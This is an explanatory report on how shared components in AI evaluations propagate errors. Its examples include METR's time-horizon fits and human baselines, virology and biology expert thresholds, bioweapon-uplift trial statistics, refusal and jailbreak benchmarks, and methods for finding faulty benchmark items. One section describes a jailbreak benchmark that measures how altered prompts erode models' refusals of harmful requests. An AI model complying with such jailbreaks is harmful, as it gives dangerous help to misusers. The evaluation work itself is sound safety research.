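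The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The early part of the trend line has therefore not been tested in the same way as the recent part.

### A mistake in the analysis code

The calculation applied to human times and model results is also a shared component. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code included a regularisation term, which is a penalty on extreme values in a statistical fit. It penalised steep slopes, so every model's success curve was flatter than the data justified.

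The effect depended on the model. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the end of the range, where few tasks constrain it. Flattening that curve moves the crossing later and lengthens the horizon. For weak models, the mistake tended to shorten the horizon. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

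The mistake made progress look somewhat faster than it was. It also affected the horizons in the table above, which METR published before the correction. Still, a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by that much and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time between them would rise by about 5%.

Anyone who downloaded METR's data and code before March would have reproduced the published horizons, including the mistake. A separately written analysis would have had a better chance of exposing it. METR's later tests of other curves show how much the horizons depend on the curve fitting. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

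### Objections to the participants and their pay

Critics have questioned whose times make up the human baseline and why those people worked at the speed they did. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR found its participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts and that the average task had only about three successful attempts. In Witkin's view, the group is too small and unrepresentative to show how fast software engineers work in general.

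METR's claim is about a narrower group than engineers in general. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates, that the participants were skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It compares them to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. METR says that top engineers would be faster, and that different conventions about the human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. It argues that consistency matters most. That is true for the trend, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a 12-hour horizon means.

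Familiarity with a project can greatly affect a human baseline. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real problems from one of METR's software projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If these few problems were typical, a model with a one-hour time horizon measured against contractors would have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes measured against maintainers.

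METR's bonuses rewarded speed, which weakens Witkin's further objection that paying participants by the hour rewards slow work. As Witkin describes the scheme, participants earned $50 to $100 an hour. Those who succeeded also received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and the fastest received a further full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, success added $160 and finishing first another $320, while an extra hour of work added only $80. Participants with a good chance of finishing first therefore had a strong reason to hurry, though those with no chance could gain by working slowly.

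Kwa and colleagues worried about a different incentive. Contractors could often earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on to a task that suited them better. Only 286 of 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. METR cites this incentive as one reason for discarding failed attempts, since many of them were poor evidence of a task's difficulty. Discarding them may make METR's times too short for long tasks, on which often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

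The same incentives affect comparisons based on success rates. If METR calculated its participants' time horizon the way it does for models, the result would be about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates anyway, because people also become less reliable on longer tasks, and suggests that models would reach human level around 2026 or 2027. Holding people and models to the same standard is fair, but this baseline probably makes models look closer to people than they are, since a participant who gives up because another task pays better has not reached the limit of their ability.

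### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

Even perfectly measured human times might be a poor guide to how difficult tasks are for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from those results, and allowed the relationship between difficulty and human time to be nonlinear where the data supported it.

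The time humans took on a task predicted its difficulty well over the whole range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of several GPT-4-era models changed substantially in this analysis, some enough to fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

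Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). This supports METR's ordering and spacing of the models but doesn't confirm the doubling time, because the researchers chose the scale that gave the closest match.

The result may not carry over to other tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR itself found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in video understanding. They also see no reason to assume that tasks of several days will follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

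### Who reuses the horizons

The chart has had a wider audience than most evaluation results. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest value. Nguyen and Fithian say the chart helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

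Policymakers also get the figures second-hand. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. They wrote that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, and cited "one study" as the source. The numbers match METR's estimates for o1 and GPT-5. A reader who has also seen METR's chart might take them for independent confirmation.

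Forecasters depend on both the level and the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, argued from the release of Time Horizon 1.1 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and that this suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 2.3-fold error in the human times moves the date of any milestone about five months earlier or later. The assumed shape of future growth can matter much more. METR notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single parameter for how growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

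Other researchers use METR's data to study how AI agents fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts how Ord first explained the data with a constant chance of failure per minute of human time, which would give each agent a half-life. Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve:

probability of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the chance of failure per minute is constant, and if κ is below 1, the chance falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. An error in the human times by a constant factor changes only s, but an error that grows with task length divides κ by γ. If the recorded times of eight-hour tasks were twice too long compared with those of one-minute tasks, a true κ of 1 would appear as 0.9. For it to appear as 0.6, they would have to be about 60 times too long, so errors in the human times alone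 can't plausibly explain the lowest values. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* offers another explanation. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over them makes the chance of failure seem to fall even if it is constant within each task.

Revisions don't reach all these users at the same time. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 18 minutes on the old tasks and 3 hours and 34 minutes on the new ones. Lee gave it as 3 hours in April 2026, after METR had corrected its code. The FAQ on METR's own page still mentioned 2 hours and 17 minutes after an update in May. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to the original chart, which showed seven months. Four months is close to the later figure of 131 days.

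By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. It also found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment.

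Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on messy everyday work, and that the horizons at OpenAI grow more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. A constant error in METR's human times could explain why the horizons are shorter, but not why they grow more slowly. The difference in tasks is more likely to explain both, since METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have clear criteria for success.

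Longer tasks will also make the human baseline harder to measure. Having three people attempt each of 31 thirty-hour tasks would take 2,790 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined, and many of the attempts would probably fail. If METR relies on estimates instead, it can time people on a random sample of the long tasks to check whether the estimates become less accurate as tasks get longer, which is what anyone using the recent trend most needs to know.

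## How does reuse affect safety evaluations and release decisions?

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it refuses harmful requests. They often compare the result with a threshold, such as the average score of human experts, and add safeguards if the model reaches it. The tests, expert scores and control groups behind these decisions are shared components too.

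### Why thresholds are more exposed than rankings

A common error often leaves the order of models unchanged, but it can move all of them across a threshold. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores at least 50% on a test of a dangerous ability, and a fifth of the tasks are faulty. The formula for flawed items gives these scores for two models that would get 60% and 40% on a sound test:

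| The faulty fifth | Score of the 60% model | Score of the 40% model | True accuracy needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all tasks are sound | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Broken tasks that no model can pass | 48% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Leaked or gameable tasks that every model passes | 68% | 52% | 37.5% |

The developer releases the more capable model without the safeguards when tasks are broken, and restricts the less capable one unnecessarily when tasks are leaked or gameable. The ranking is correct in every row, so checking it would not reveal either mistake.

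Broken tasks may have affected one of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. To test whether the models could do two to eight hours of software engineering on their own, the company chose 42 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that should take a person more than an hour. The threshold was a pass rate above 50%. Opus 4 passed 16.6 tasks on average and Sonnet 4 passed 15.4. If nine of the tasks were impossible to pass, Opus 4 solved just over half of the other 33. If twelve were impossible, Sonnet 4 also solved more than half of the rest.

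OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark makes such numbers plausible, but it gave no separate figure for these 42 tasks, and models sometimes pass faulty tasks from memory.

Anthropic also tests several versions of each model during training and gives all the scores to the people who decide on safeguards. This makes them less likely to miss an ability because of one unlucky run. It doesn't help with broken tasks, because every version gets the same tasks.

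Leaks had the opposite effect in six computational biology tests meant to measure how well models analyse new pathogens. On some of them, models could get very high scores by finding published results or recalling them from training. Many answers exceeded the lower threshold on two of the tests. Anthropic still concluded that both models were far from speeding up such research, and leaks could only have made them look more capable. Overstating ability is the safer error in tests of dangerous abilities, because it leads to unnecessary restrictions rather than risking weak safeguards on a dangerous model.

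Developers also reuse each other's safety results. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares its model with Claude on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, using scores Anthropic published. Those scores cover only 37 of the challenges, while Meta's cover all 40. A model that solved all 37 could score anywhere from 92.5% to 100% on the full set. Meta notes the difference, so readers can allow for it.

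### The expert baseline for virology

Several developers use the same expert score to judge whether a model knows a dangerous amount about viruses. The score comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio made to test knowledge of how to solve practical problems in the laboratory. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. After both steps, 322 questions remained, 221 of which included an image.

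SecureBio measured the human baseline by giving virologists questions that matched their declared specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1%. They could use the internet, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). They had to select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones, which is harder than picking one answer out of four.

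The developers' reports repeat these conditions only in part:

| Model | Questions | Expert baseline | Difference from the experts' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | With images, same answer format | 22.1% | The prompt included ten solved examples |
| Grok 4 | Text-only part | 22.1% | The baseline also covers questions with images |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 350 questions | 22.1% | The experts' test had 322 questions |
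| Beam | 107 text-only questions | 21.1% | Separate baseline for the text-only part |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) concludes from the comparison that Grok 4's performance is "superhuman". The right baseline for text-only questions is probably closer to the 21.1% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The one-point difference doesn't matter here, because Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's programming interface and 71% in the web version. The gap between those two versions is 11 times as large as the error in the baseline.

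OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the 22.1% baseline a median, although SecureBio reported it as an average. The Beam report counts 279 questions in the full test, 43 fewer than SecureBio, but 107 in the text-only part instead of 101. Removing questions without reclassifying any could not have made the text-only part larger. Without a list of the changes, readers can't tell whether the original baseline still applies.

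Using the 22.1% expert baseline for a whole test has another drawback, because each expert answered only questions from their own field. SecureBio therefore also compared models with each expert on the questions that expert had answered. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists in this matched comparison. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat all of them. These individual comparisons can be unreliable when an expert answered few questions. On another SecureBio test, the only expert to outperform GPT-5.5 had answered two.

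Errors in VCT's answer key should partly cancel in these comparisons, since they affect both experts and models. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists, and the low human average means that individual specialists often disagree with it.

Anthropic used the 22.1% figure as its threshold and called the test saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 exceeded it. Ho and Berg consider it a mistake to call the test saturated, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Both views have merit, because a test that every new model passes can no longer rule out a dangerous ability but can still measure improvement, as GPT-5.5's higher score confirmed.

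### Two baselines for one set of protocol questions

LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, also comes with human baselines. Anthropic used four of its multiple-choice tests and set the threshold for each at human level. Claude Opus 4 reached or exceeded the human score on three, but was well below it on the test about scientific figures. The system card calls the human baselines clear reference points but doesn't describe how many people took part or what tools they had.

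In *LABBench2*, the successor to LAB-Bench, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) repeat the original paper's caveats about the human baseline for DNA cloning, one of the three tests on which Opus 4 reached human level. They also note that many of the cloning questions are easier with specialised software. Anthropic tested its models without search or bioinformatics tools, so the scores may understate what someone with such software could achieve.

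OpenAI measured a new human baseline when it changed the format of ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench that uses laboratory protocols with errors introduced into them. It turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and tested 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. In May 2026, every model in OpenAI's comparison still scored below the experts' 54%. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had already matched the human baseline on the multiple-choice version.

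These results are compatible because the question formats and baselines differ. OpenAI calls its 54% a consensus baseline. If that means the experts combined their answers, it is a stricter standard than the average of their individual scores.

More realistic tasks can lower scores considerably. Laurent and colleagues found that models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. LABBench2 replaces multiple choice with open answers and often requires models to find the right paper or file themselves. Most of its questions are also new, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the format alone.

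### What the biology benchmarks can show

Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Benchmarks, which they define as sets of closed questions graded automatically, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They consider VCT the most informative of the common benchmarks because it covers practical knowledge that someone working with dangerous viruses would need. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

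Ho and Berg think a low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because written questions don't test manual skill or access to a laboratory. They still think Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out a serious risk. xAI lists VCT and LAB-Bench in its model card for Grok 4.6, so these limits still affect new reports.

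### Two models and one control group

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, rather than what it can do alone. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

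| Group | Average score | Uplift (score divided by control score) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

All participants made critical mistakes in their plans. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. It decided that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3, but that Opus 4 was too close to rule out the need for them. Other tests also contributed to these decisions.

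The card reports only one control score, and both ratios fit it, so the two models were evidently compared with the same control group. An error in that score would change both results in the same direction:

| If the control score should have been | Uplift from Sonnet 4 | Uplift from Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 22.5% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

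The uplift from Opus 4 is 1.5 times that from Sonnet 4 in every row, but a control score only 2.5 points lower would have put Opus 4 at the limit of the acceptable range. A difference that small could easily happen by chance, since the average of nine people has a standard error of 4.3 points if the ±13% is the standard deviation between participants.

Two differences from the same control score have a correlation of 0.5 when all the scores have equal errors. Here the correlation is higher because the control score is small and its error is proportionally large. If the margins are defined the same way for each group and the groups are the same size, the logarithms of the two ratios have a correlation of about 0.83. The trial therefore gives much better evidence of which model helps more than of how far either model is from the threshold.

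A ratio also keeps some grading errors that subtraction would cancel. If Deloitte graded so strictly that every group lost five points, the differences between groups would still be right, but the corrected scores of 30%, 47% and 68% would give uplifts of 1.6 and 2.3 instead of 1.7 and 2.5.

Ho and Berg noticed a more basic problem, that the upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 5 would require a score of 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have had an uplift of more than 4, however dangerous it was. Anthropic doesn't give the range of possible scores or explain how it chose the threshold.

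The comparison with earlier models was more careful. Deloitte had changed its grading rules since the Claude Sonnet 3.7 trial, so it applied the new rules to that model too and got an uplift of 1.53. But the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably less capable than the released model, so the result may understate the uplift from Sonnet 4, which received the weaker safeguards.

### Unequal resources in the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

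Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 against a higher threshold, CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the very specialised experts needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace those experts. An outside review of the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached the threshold, but criticised Anthropic's assessment.

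One of the automated tests, which Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, asked people and the model to analyse and design RNA sequences. People were told to spend at most two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The reviewers noted that a million tokens cost $50, while specialists earn the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do.

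The estimate is rough because the reviewers' prices alone give a ratio anywhere between 6 and 15, and money is a poor measure of whether two budgets are equivalent. A model can also read and write far more text in two hours than a person can. The important question is whether the model's score would still rise with a larger budget, and the reviewers sensibly asked Anthropic to test this or justify the limit. If the score does rise, every model Anthropic has tested with the same limit may look weaker relative to people than it is.

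The assessment also relied heavily on a small group of specialists, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them judged the help with chemical weapons. If several of them share a mistaken view of what makes weapons development difficult, testing more models with the same people won't correct it. The reviewers recommended more experts and an independent assessment. Anthropic already treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so the dispute concerned only the higher threshold.

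### Shared requests in refusal tests

Refusal tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. They often reuse requests from older collections. JailbreakBench, for example, took a little under half of its 100 requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. A model that refuses every request in two overlapping tests has therefore refused fewer distinct requests than the tests' combined total. If two tests of 100 requests share 45 and a model always responds to a given request in the same way, the sampling errors of the two scores have a correlation of 0.45. Together, the two tests provide about as much information as 1.4 independent tests of the same size.

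Published test requests can also enter training data. A model may then refuse the familiar wording but comply with a new version, so leaks make it look safer than it is. Leaks have the opposite effect on tests of dangerous abilities, where they make the model look more dangerous.

Tests with the same name may also measure different things. Meta modified StrongREJECT, another refusal test, to match its own content policy. Scores from the modified version can't be compared directly with scores from the original, but they can still be used to compare the models Meta tested with it.

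Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compare each model with itself. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers selected 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and gave them to eight open models in plain form and then in versions altered by known jailbreaks. They call the fall in the share of safe answers the resilience gap:

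resilience gap = safe share for plain requests − safe share for altered requests

The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. An earlier version of the benchmark had found a gap of 19.8 points, but the models, requests, jailbreaks and judges all changed between the two versions. Maple and colleagues rightly warn against treating the smaller gap as evidence that models have become safer.

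Each model's own baseline accounts for differences in how often models comply with plain requests, but it does not remove all errors by the AI judges. In a check against 859 human-labelled answers, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark as a whole, because an error rate of 37.9% would have led them to flag at least that share of all answers, which is more than they did. The rate may have been lower because plain refusals are easy to recognise.

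If the judges make more mistakes on altered requests, they can create a gap even when the model behaves the same way in both conditions. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are unsafe in each condition, but the judges wrongly flag 5% of the safe answers to plain requests and 13% of the safe answers to altered ones. The measured gap would be 7.6 points, almost exactly the published average. The judges' error rates therefore need to be measured separately in each condition, though this example doesn't show that the published gap is wrong.

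The benchmark's grades depend on another shared baseline, a fixed reference model. Each grade is based on the tested model's share of unsafe answers divided by the reference model's share, and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as "Good". If the true shares are 4% for the tested model and 2% for the reference model, the ratio is 2 and the grade should be "Fair". If safe answers wrongly marked unsafe add ten percentage points to both shares, the ratio falls to 14/12, or about 1.2, and the tested model is graded "Good".

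Maple and colleagues also disclose that a version of one tested model helped write the altered requests for one jailbreak, which may have put the tested model at a disadvantage. They discovered this after running the tests, kept the model in the evaluation, and calculated that removing the jailbreak would not change the model's grade.

### Drift from one model to the next

Developers sometimes justify a release by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. A series of such comparisons can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose a test can detect only drops of six points or more in how often models refuse harmful requests, and each new model scores four points lower than the last. No single comparison would detect the decline, but after five releases it would total 20 points.

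OpenAI's results for its Instant models show a similar pattern in one category. The table gives the share of acceptable answers to difficult requests for sexual content involving minors:

| Model | Acceptable answers | Change from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 92.4% | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 90.8% | −1.6 points |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.5% | −6.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 81.0% | −3.5 points |

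OpenAI tested only the last change for statistical significance, and described GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to its predecessor in this category. Over the four models, the share of unacceptable answers rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. The number of requests isn't published, so readers can't check whether the total change is significant. This category is one of the worst of the eight. In another, nonviolent illegal behaviour, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 9.3% to 4.3%. OpenAI chose requests that earlier models had handled badly and left out its additional safeguards, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

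The same problem can affect tests of dangerous abilities. SecureBio's "creative biology" questions had no human baseline when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, so the company compared it with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 ± 0.10, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large increase in ability. It warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide that a threshold has been crossed, and did not rely on the test to rule out its next risk level. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%, so both models may already have been far above human level.

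Another judgement in the same assessment did depend partly on the previous model. An expert on biological weapons found Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards, which had been far below the threshold. This comparison is a reasonable argument for one release, but each further small increase in capability would bring models closer to the threshold.

Comparing every new model with the same early model, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal gradual changes. Anthropic's general standard for biological risk already compares a model's help with a fixed baseline, which is what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

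## How can hidden dependence between results be detected?

People often discover shared components by accident, while reading a model's answers or rerunning an old test. Evaluators can also look for them deliberately. Tracing and text search show which results depend on the same material. Item statistics, comparisons with the answer key and substitution tests help show whether that material is faulty.

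### Tracing components to their sources

Tracing works from records:

1. For each result, list the questions, answer key, environment, harness, scorer and baselines, with the version of each.
2. For each component, note what its makers built it from, and repeat this for every source until no earlier one remains.
3. Compare the lists. Any source that appears on two of them is a shared component, even if the two benchmarks have different names.
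4. Compare the checksums of files that should be identical. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if someone edits a single stored answer.

Tracing tests back to their sources is the step evaluators are most likely to skip. MMLU-Pro and Global-MMLU, for example, both derive from MMLU, though they look like separate tests. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) used AI agents to trace the origins of training datasets. It found questions from benchmarks such as Omni-Math and LiveCodeBench in 19 datasets, and could trace leaked questions back through the earlier datasets they came from. Scanning each dataset separately would reveal the leaks but not their common origin.

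Tracing can reveal a shared component that has no known fault, which is useful because someone may find a fault later, but it misses any source that nobody recorded.

### Searching for shared questions

When records are missing, evaluators can search the text itself. The table shows how three kinds of search would treat the hospital benchmark's question "How many patients returned within thirty days of discharge?" The third column gives the share of the question's seven three-word sequences that also appear in the other text.

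| Text found elsewhere | Exact match | Shared word sequences | Similar meaning | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many patients returned within thirty days of discharge? | Yes | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Within thirty days of discharge, how many patients returned? | No | 71% | Yes | Yes |
| Count the readmissions in the month after patients went home. | No | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| How many patients returned within sixty days of discharge? | No | 57% | Yes | No |

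Exact matching misses a copied question if any of its wording has changed. Looser searches find more copies, but they also return different questions with similar wording, so someone has to check the matches.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used exact matching to find duplicates in a large collection of Taiwanese exam questions. Exams often reprint a question with its answer options in a new order, so it sorted each question's options before comparing, and found 31,312 groups of duplicates. Reordering can also change the letter of the correct answer, so stored answers should be compared by their text. In another dataset, comparing letters produced 322 apparent conflicts between duplicates, but comparing text left only one.

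Duplicates also provide an easy way to check an answer key, because if two copies of a question have conflicting answers, at least one answer must be wrong. *OpenTWBench* found disagreements in 27 groups of duplicates, and manual review showed that only two were real. The small number of real disagreements is weak evidence that the other answers are right, because anyone who copies a question usually copies any mistake in its answer too.

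Searches that allow for rewording find overlaps that exact search misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that tolerates replaced, added and missing words, lists 36 such overlaps with benchmark questions, and manual checks confirmed that several had the same content in different words. An AI model can also compare meanings, but it makes mistakes. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a Gemini model missed 30% of the duplicates in which one programming problem formed part of another.

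Evaluators can plant known duplicates to check that a search for duplicates works at all. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) added five exact copies of benchmark questions to its own set of 420 before comparing the set with each of three benchmarks. Exact copies are the easiest duplicates to find, so planting reworded ones as well would have been a stronger test.

### Correlations between whole benchmarks

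Evaluators who have only the final scores can measure how closely benchmarks agree when ranking the same models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) did this for 54 benchmarks. It started with the benchmark least correlated with the others, then repeatedly added the one that overlapped least with those already chosen. After 12 benchmarks, each remaining benchmark correlated at 0.7 or higher with one of the 12. With a different method, *BenchScope* (2026) found that the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines several benchmarks, provides about as much information as 1.7 independent measures.

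High correlations between scores on different tests are a good reason not to count ten high scores as ten separate findings. But they are poor evidence that the tests share a component, because capable models tend to do well on most tests, even tests with nothing in common. A low correlation also does not rule out a shared error, because an error that lowers every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged.

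### Questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass

Results for individual questions reveal more. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. They prove that if the average captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, the results must follow the Rasch model from educational testing:

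probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Under this statistical model, a more able AI model has a better chance of answering each question correctly, so weak models should do better than strong ones on a question only by chance.

Suppose that whoever wrote the hospital benchmark's answer key forgot patients who came back to a different ward, and so stored 212 instead of 221. Strong models count these patients and lose the point, while weaker models make the same slip as the author and gain it:

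| Score on the other questions | A sound question | The question with the wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Pass | Fail |
| 70% | Pass | Fail |
| 60% | Fail | Pass |
| 50% | Pass | Fail |
| 40% | Fail | Pass |
| 30% | Fail | Pass |
| Correlation with the score | +0.68 | −0.68 |

If the three models that failed the question all answered 221, correcting the key would turn its correlation from −0.68 to +0.68.

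Truong and colleagues use three statistics to find such questions:

- The item-total correlation is the one in the table. It compares results on one question with models' total scores.
- The tetrachoric correlation compares two questions. Let a be the number of models that pass both, b and c the numbers that pass only one or only the other, and d the number that fail both. The correlation is negative when ad is smaller than bc. In the example, a and d are 0 and b and c are 3, so it is as negative as it can be. Averaging a question's correlations with all the others gives one number per question.
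- The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with all the others and divides the sum by the amount of variation expected from chance.

Researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious in each to reviewers, who included doctors, a specialist in mathematics assessment and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real faults, and the rate was lower on the other eight. An earlier review of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had found faults in 88 of 997 questions, so a question picked from it at random would have been faulty about 9% of the time.

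Some of the faults were in the scorer. One GSM8K question about the price of ice cream had the correct answer 7, but the scorer rejected "$7.00". A reviewer who read only the question and the answer key would have found nothing wrong.

The method can't detect a faulty question that every model fails, because the results don't vary and there is no correlation to calculate. It would therefore have missed most of the errors in FrontierMath, where a wrong stored answer usually meant that no model got credit. It can also wrongly flag sound questions that test an unusual skill, because models that are good at that skill may be weak at everything else.

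It also needs a lot of data. With only six models, as in the example, chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.68. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from the same developer tend to fail in the same way. Few public collections are complete enough. According to *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), the question-level data in Every Eval Ever covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks, but only 15% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. As a result, 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common.

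### When all the models disagree with the answer key

Questions that every model fails need a different check. Evaluators can check whether the models all gave the same wrong answer. If they did, a specialist should work through the question, preferably without seeing the stored answer.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option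 for the other.

One of the disputed questions was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the standard textbook answer.

At least 91% of the disputes were therefore errors in the answer key, but the method missed more errors than it found. MMLU-Redux, the set of questions rechecked in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had already corrected 85 of the keys in the sample. The models unanimously disputed only 34 of these, or 40%. If they dispute 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 they found imply a total of about 158, while the two reviews together found 114. The true total is probably higher than 158, because models are likely to notice the same mistakes that people notice, and the method may catch fewer than 40% of the rest.

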